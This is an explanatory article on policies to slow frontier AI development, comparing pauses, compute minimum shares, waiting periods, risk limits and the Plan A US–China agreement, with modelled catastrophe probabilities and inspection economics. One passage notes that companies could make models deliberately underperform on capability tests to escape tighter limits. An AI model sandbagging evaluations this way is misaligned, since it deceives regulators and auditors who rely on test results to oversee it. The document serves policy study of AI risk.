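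The developer can use the other seven-eighths for customers or for safety research. Gan looks for the cheapest division of compute that keeps the monthly hazard below a fixed limit and delays no milestone by more than a year. In the main scenario, the developer does only safety research for 7.5 months. It then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose about half the value of the services they would have received over the first two years, but about 4% over five years. The remaining probability of catastrophe is 8%.

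Holding progress to its pre-pause speed gets harder as a pause gets longer. If compute keeps quadrupling every year, capability research could use only about 3% of it after a two-year pause and 0.05% after a five-year pause. Regulators would struggle to enforce a limit that small, since safety research can also make models more capable. In one of its examples, the AI Futures Project assumes that using a quarter of compute for safety research advances capabilities as much as using another 5% for capability research, which is about a hundred times the 0.05% limit. The identity also includes only compute, so the share would have to be even smaller if researchers found better algorithms during the pause.

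### Four rules for slowing development

The AI Futures Project proposes four rules that the US government could impose on US companies. It would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty, using either the second or the third but not both.

The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, meant as a stopgap. The second sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions. Auditors wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay for the work alone and share the benefits with its competitors.

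The third rule makes companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after they finish training a model before they use it in AI research. Under the fourth rule, outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is creating, and the government sets a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

A government could end the pause by switching to the minimum shares. In Gan's equation, research speed rises with the square root of research compute. After a one-year pause, 5% of a company's compute equals 20% of the compute it had before the pause, so progress restarts at about 63% of its old speed. After a two-year pause, the same 5% restarts progress at about 126% of its old speed. If safety research contributes as much as another 5%, these figures rise to 89% and 179%. A longer pause therefore requires higher minimum shares to prevent a fast restart.

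The project's answer is to adjust the shares as capabilities change. The government would measure what the latest internal models can do and tighten or relax the rule accordingly. This is a form of gradual lifting whose pace depends on results rather than a timetable, and it should cope better with surprises than the fixed phase-out described earlier. Companies could try to avoid tighter limits by making their models do badly on tests. According to the project, auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks.

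The project's main objection to fixed shares is that they slow development mostly at low levels of capability, but the project's aim is to add time late in the takeoff period. The waiting period for new models adds more of its delay in that late period. A risk limit would let companies move quickly while that is safe, but assessors would have to make subjective estimates of risk under pressure from the companies, and a government could use those estimates to punish a company it disliked.

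Gan's results cast some doubt on the preference for slowing down late. They cover ten sets of assumptions about safety research, with each rule tuned to cause about a year of delay.

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety research | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 15 to 71 points lower |
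| Waiting period before using new models in research | 36 points lower to 12 points higher |
| Limit on monthly risk | 74 points lower to 24 points higher |

The rules that slow development late have the least reliable effects. They keep developers at dangerous levels of capability for longer, which helps only if researchers learn enough in that time to make up for the added danger. Late delay works well when stronger models or more compute make safety research more productive, or when the danger continues after the takeoff period.

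A foreign rival makes late delay riskier. In Gan's two-country model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. If only the leading country adopts the risk limit, the chance rises to 97%, because the rival catches up just when models are most dangerous. The chance is 87% with the waiting period and 41% with a version of the minimum shares that leaves more time early.

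### Limiting chips or limiting research

Unilateral rules can provide perhaps a year of delay before a rival catches up. For a longer delay, *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out Plan A, proposes an agreement with China. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would have companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly under a verified agreement. A five-year pause would start in 2035 and could continue beyond 2040 if researchers still don't know how to make stronger systems safe.

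Plan A holds back software long before 2035. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* dates the pause in software progress from about 2030, while compute keeps growing. Plan A favors compute for safety reasons. With enough of it, developers can build very large models that reason in ordinary language that people can check, whereas more efficient algorithms may lead to models whose reasoning nobody can read.

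The drawback is a growing stock of chips that developers could turn to AI research if the agreement failed. The AI Futures Project itself calls this compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could produce a very fast takeoff. Kokotajlo says developers might restart with ten or even a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had.

Forethought's estimate is higher. Forethought calculates that compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and uses the project's estimate that ten times the compute makes AI-driven progress about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With Gan's square-root rule, the same growth gives about five weeks and just under four days. Both calculations go far beyond any evidence and ignore the time that large training runs and experiments take, but they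 suggest that safety researchers would have very little time to react.

Most of this growth comes before the 2035 pause. According to the project's figures, which Forethought cites, compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033 but only 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034. At the middle of that range, compute grows about tenfold during the five-year pause. Plan A slows growth by limiting compute and letting countries trade their allowances. After the pause, developers could restart at their old speed with a tenth of their former research share, which is much easier to enforce than the 0.05% in the earlier example.

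The harm from a fast restart depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Forethought argues that if uncontrolled AI development would almost certainly have ended in disaster anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented AI from rapidly improving itself, the chips built under Plan A could cause the acceleration the plan aims to prevent.

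Plan A is meant to deter a restart by making the extra compute easy to destroy. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep working. If one side breaks the agreement, the other destroys the violator's data centres, which should return both countries roughly to where they were before the deal.

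Forethought doubts that a government would go through with destroying a cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. China would lose a large part of its economy and might still be behind in AI, because the United States could have copied its new models elsewhere first. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or they could soon rebuild what they had lost. And if AI development had become as fast as Forethought fears, taking a few days to detect the violation or decide what to do could be too long.

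Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first, of banning new chips and factories while letting software improve slowly. A restart would then be much slower, because there would be little extra compute to use. Governments could also change their minds more easily, since adding chips later is simpler than persuading countries to destroy expensive data centres. The main drawbacks are that models built with methods people can check would be less capable, and that secret projects can steal algorithms. Better security would help against theft, as would favouring methods that work only in very large training runs. Forethought is not sure which approach is safer.

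### Why a long agreement gets harder to keep

Growth in compute can weaken an agreement even while both countries obey it. In Gan's two-country example, a follower that secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it restarts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs only 5.7.

This shortens the time in which the leader can respond. An inspection system that detects cheating within ten months is good enough at the start. A year later, the follower would already be ahead by the time the system detected the cheating. However, the leader may be overtaken and still reach the end of the takeoff period first, as it does in the same example after waiting out a full 36-month pause. The shorter response time therefore matters mainly if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

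Gan calculates how long both countries would want to keep the agreement. Inspections must make cheating unattractive, and at the start a 32% chance of detecting it in time is enough. Inspections must also cost each country less than it gains from cooperating. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, they have to become more intensive and more expensive. With Gan's illustrative costs and benefits, the agreement remains worthwhile until month 18.9. It lasts until at least month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, and until month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same safety research. It lasts only until month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

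Slower chip growth would therefore make an agreement last longer as well as prevent a sudden restart. The tenfold growth during Plan A's five-year pause is about what Gan's scenario produces in 20 months. But Plan A also lets China nearly catch up with the United States, and countries that are nearly equal have less time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up from the first day. In that case, the agreement is never worthwhile at the baseline cost of inspections.

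Governments would still have good reason to want a long pause. In Gan's simulations, a joint pause with continued safety research leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe if it lasts one year, 7% if it lasts two and 2.3% if it lasts three. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, even a two-year pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. To keep a long agreement in force, Gan suggests requiring inspectors to detect violations faster each year. If inspectors can't do this, the countries can schedule an earlier restart.
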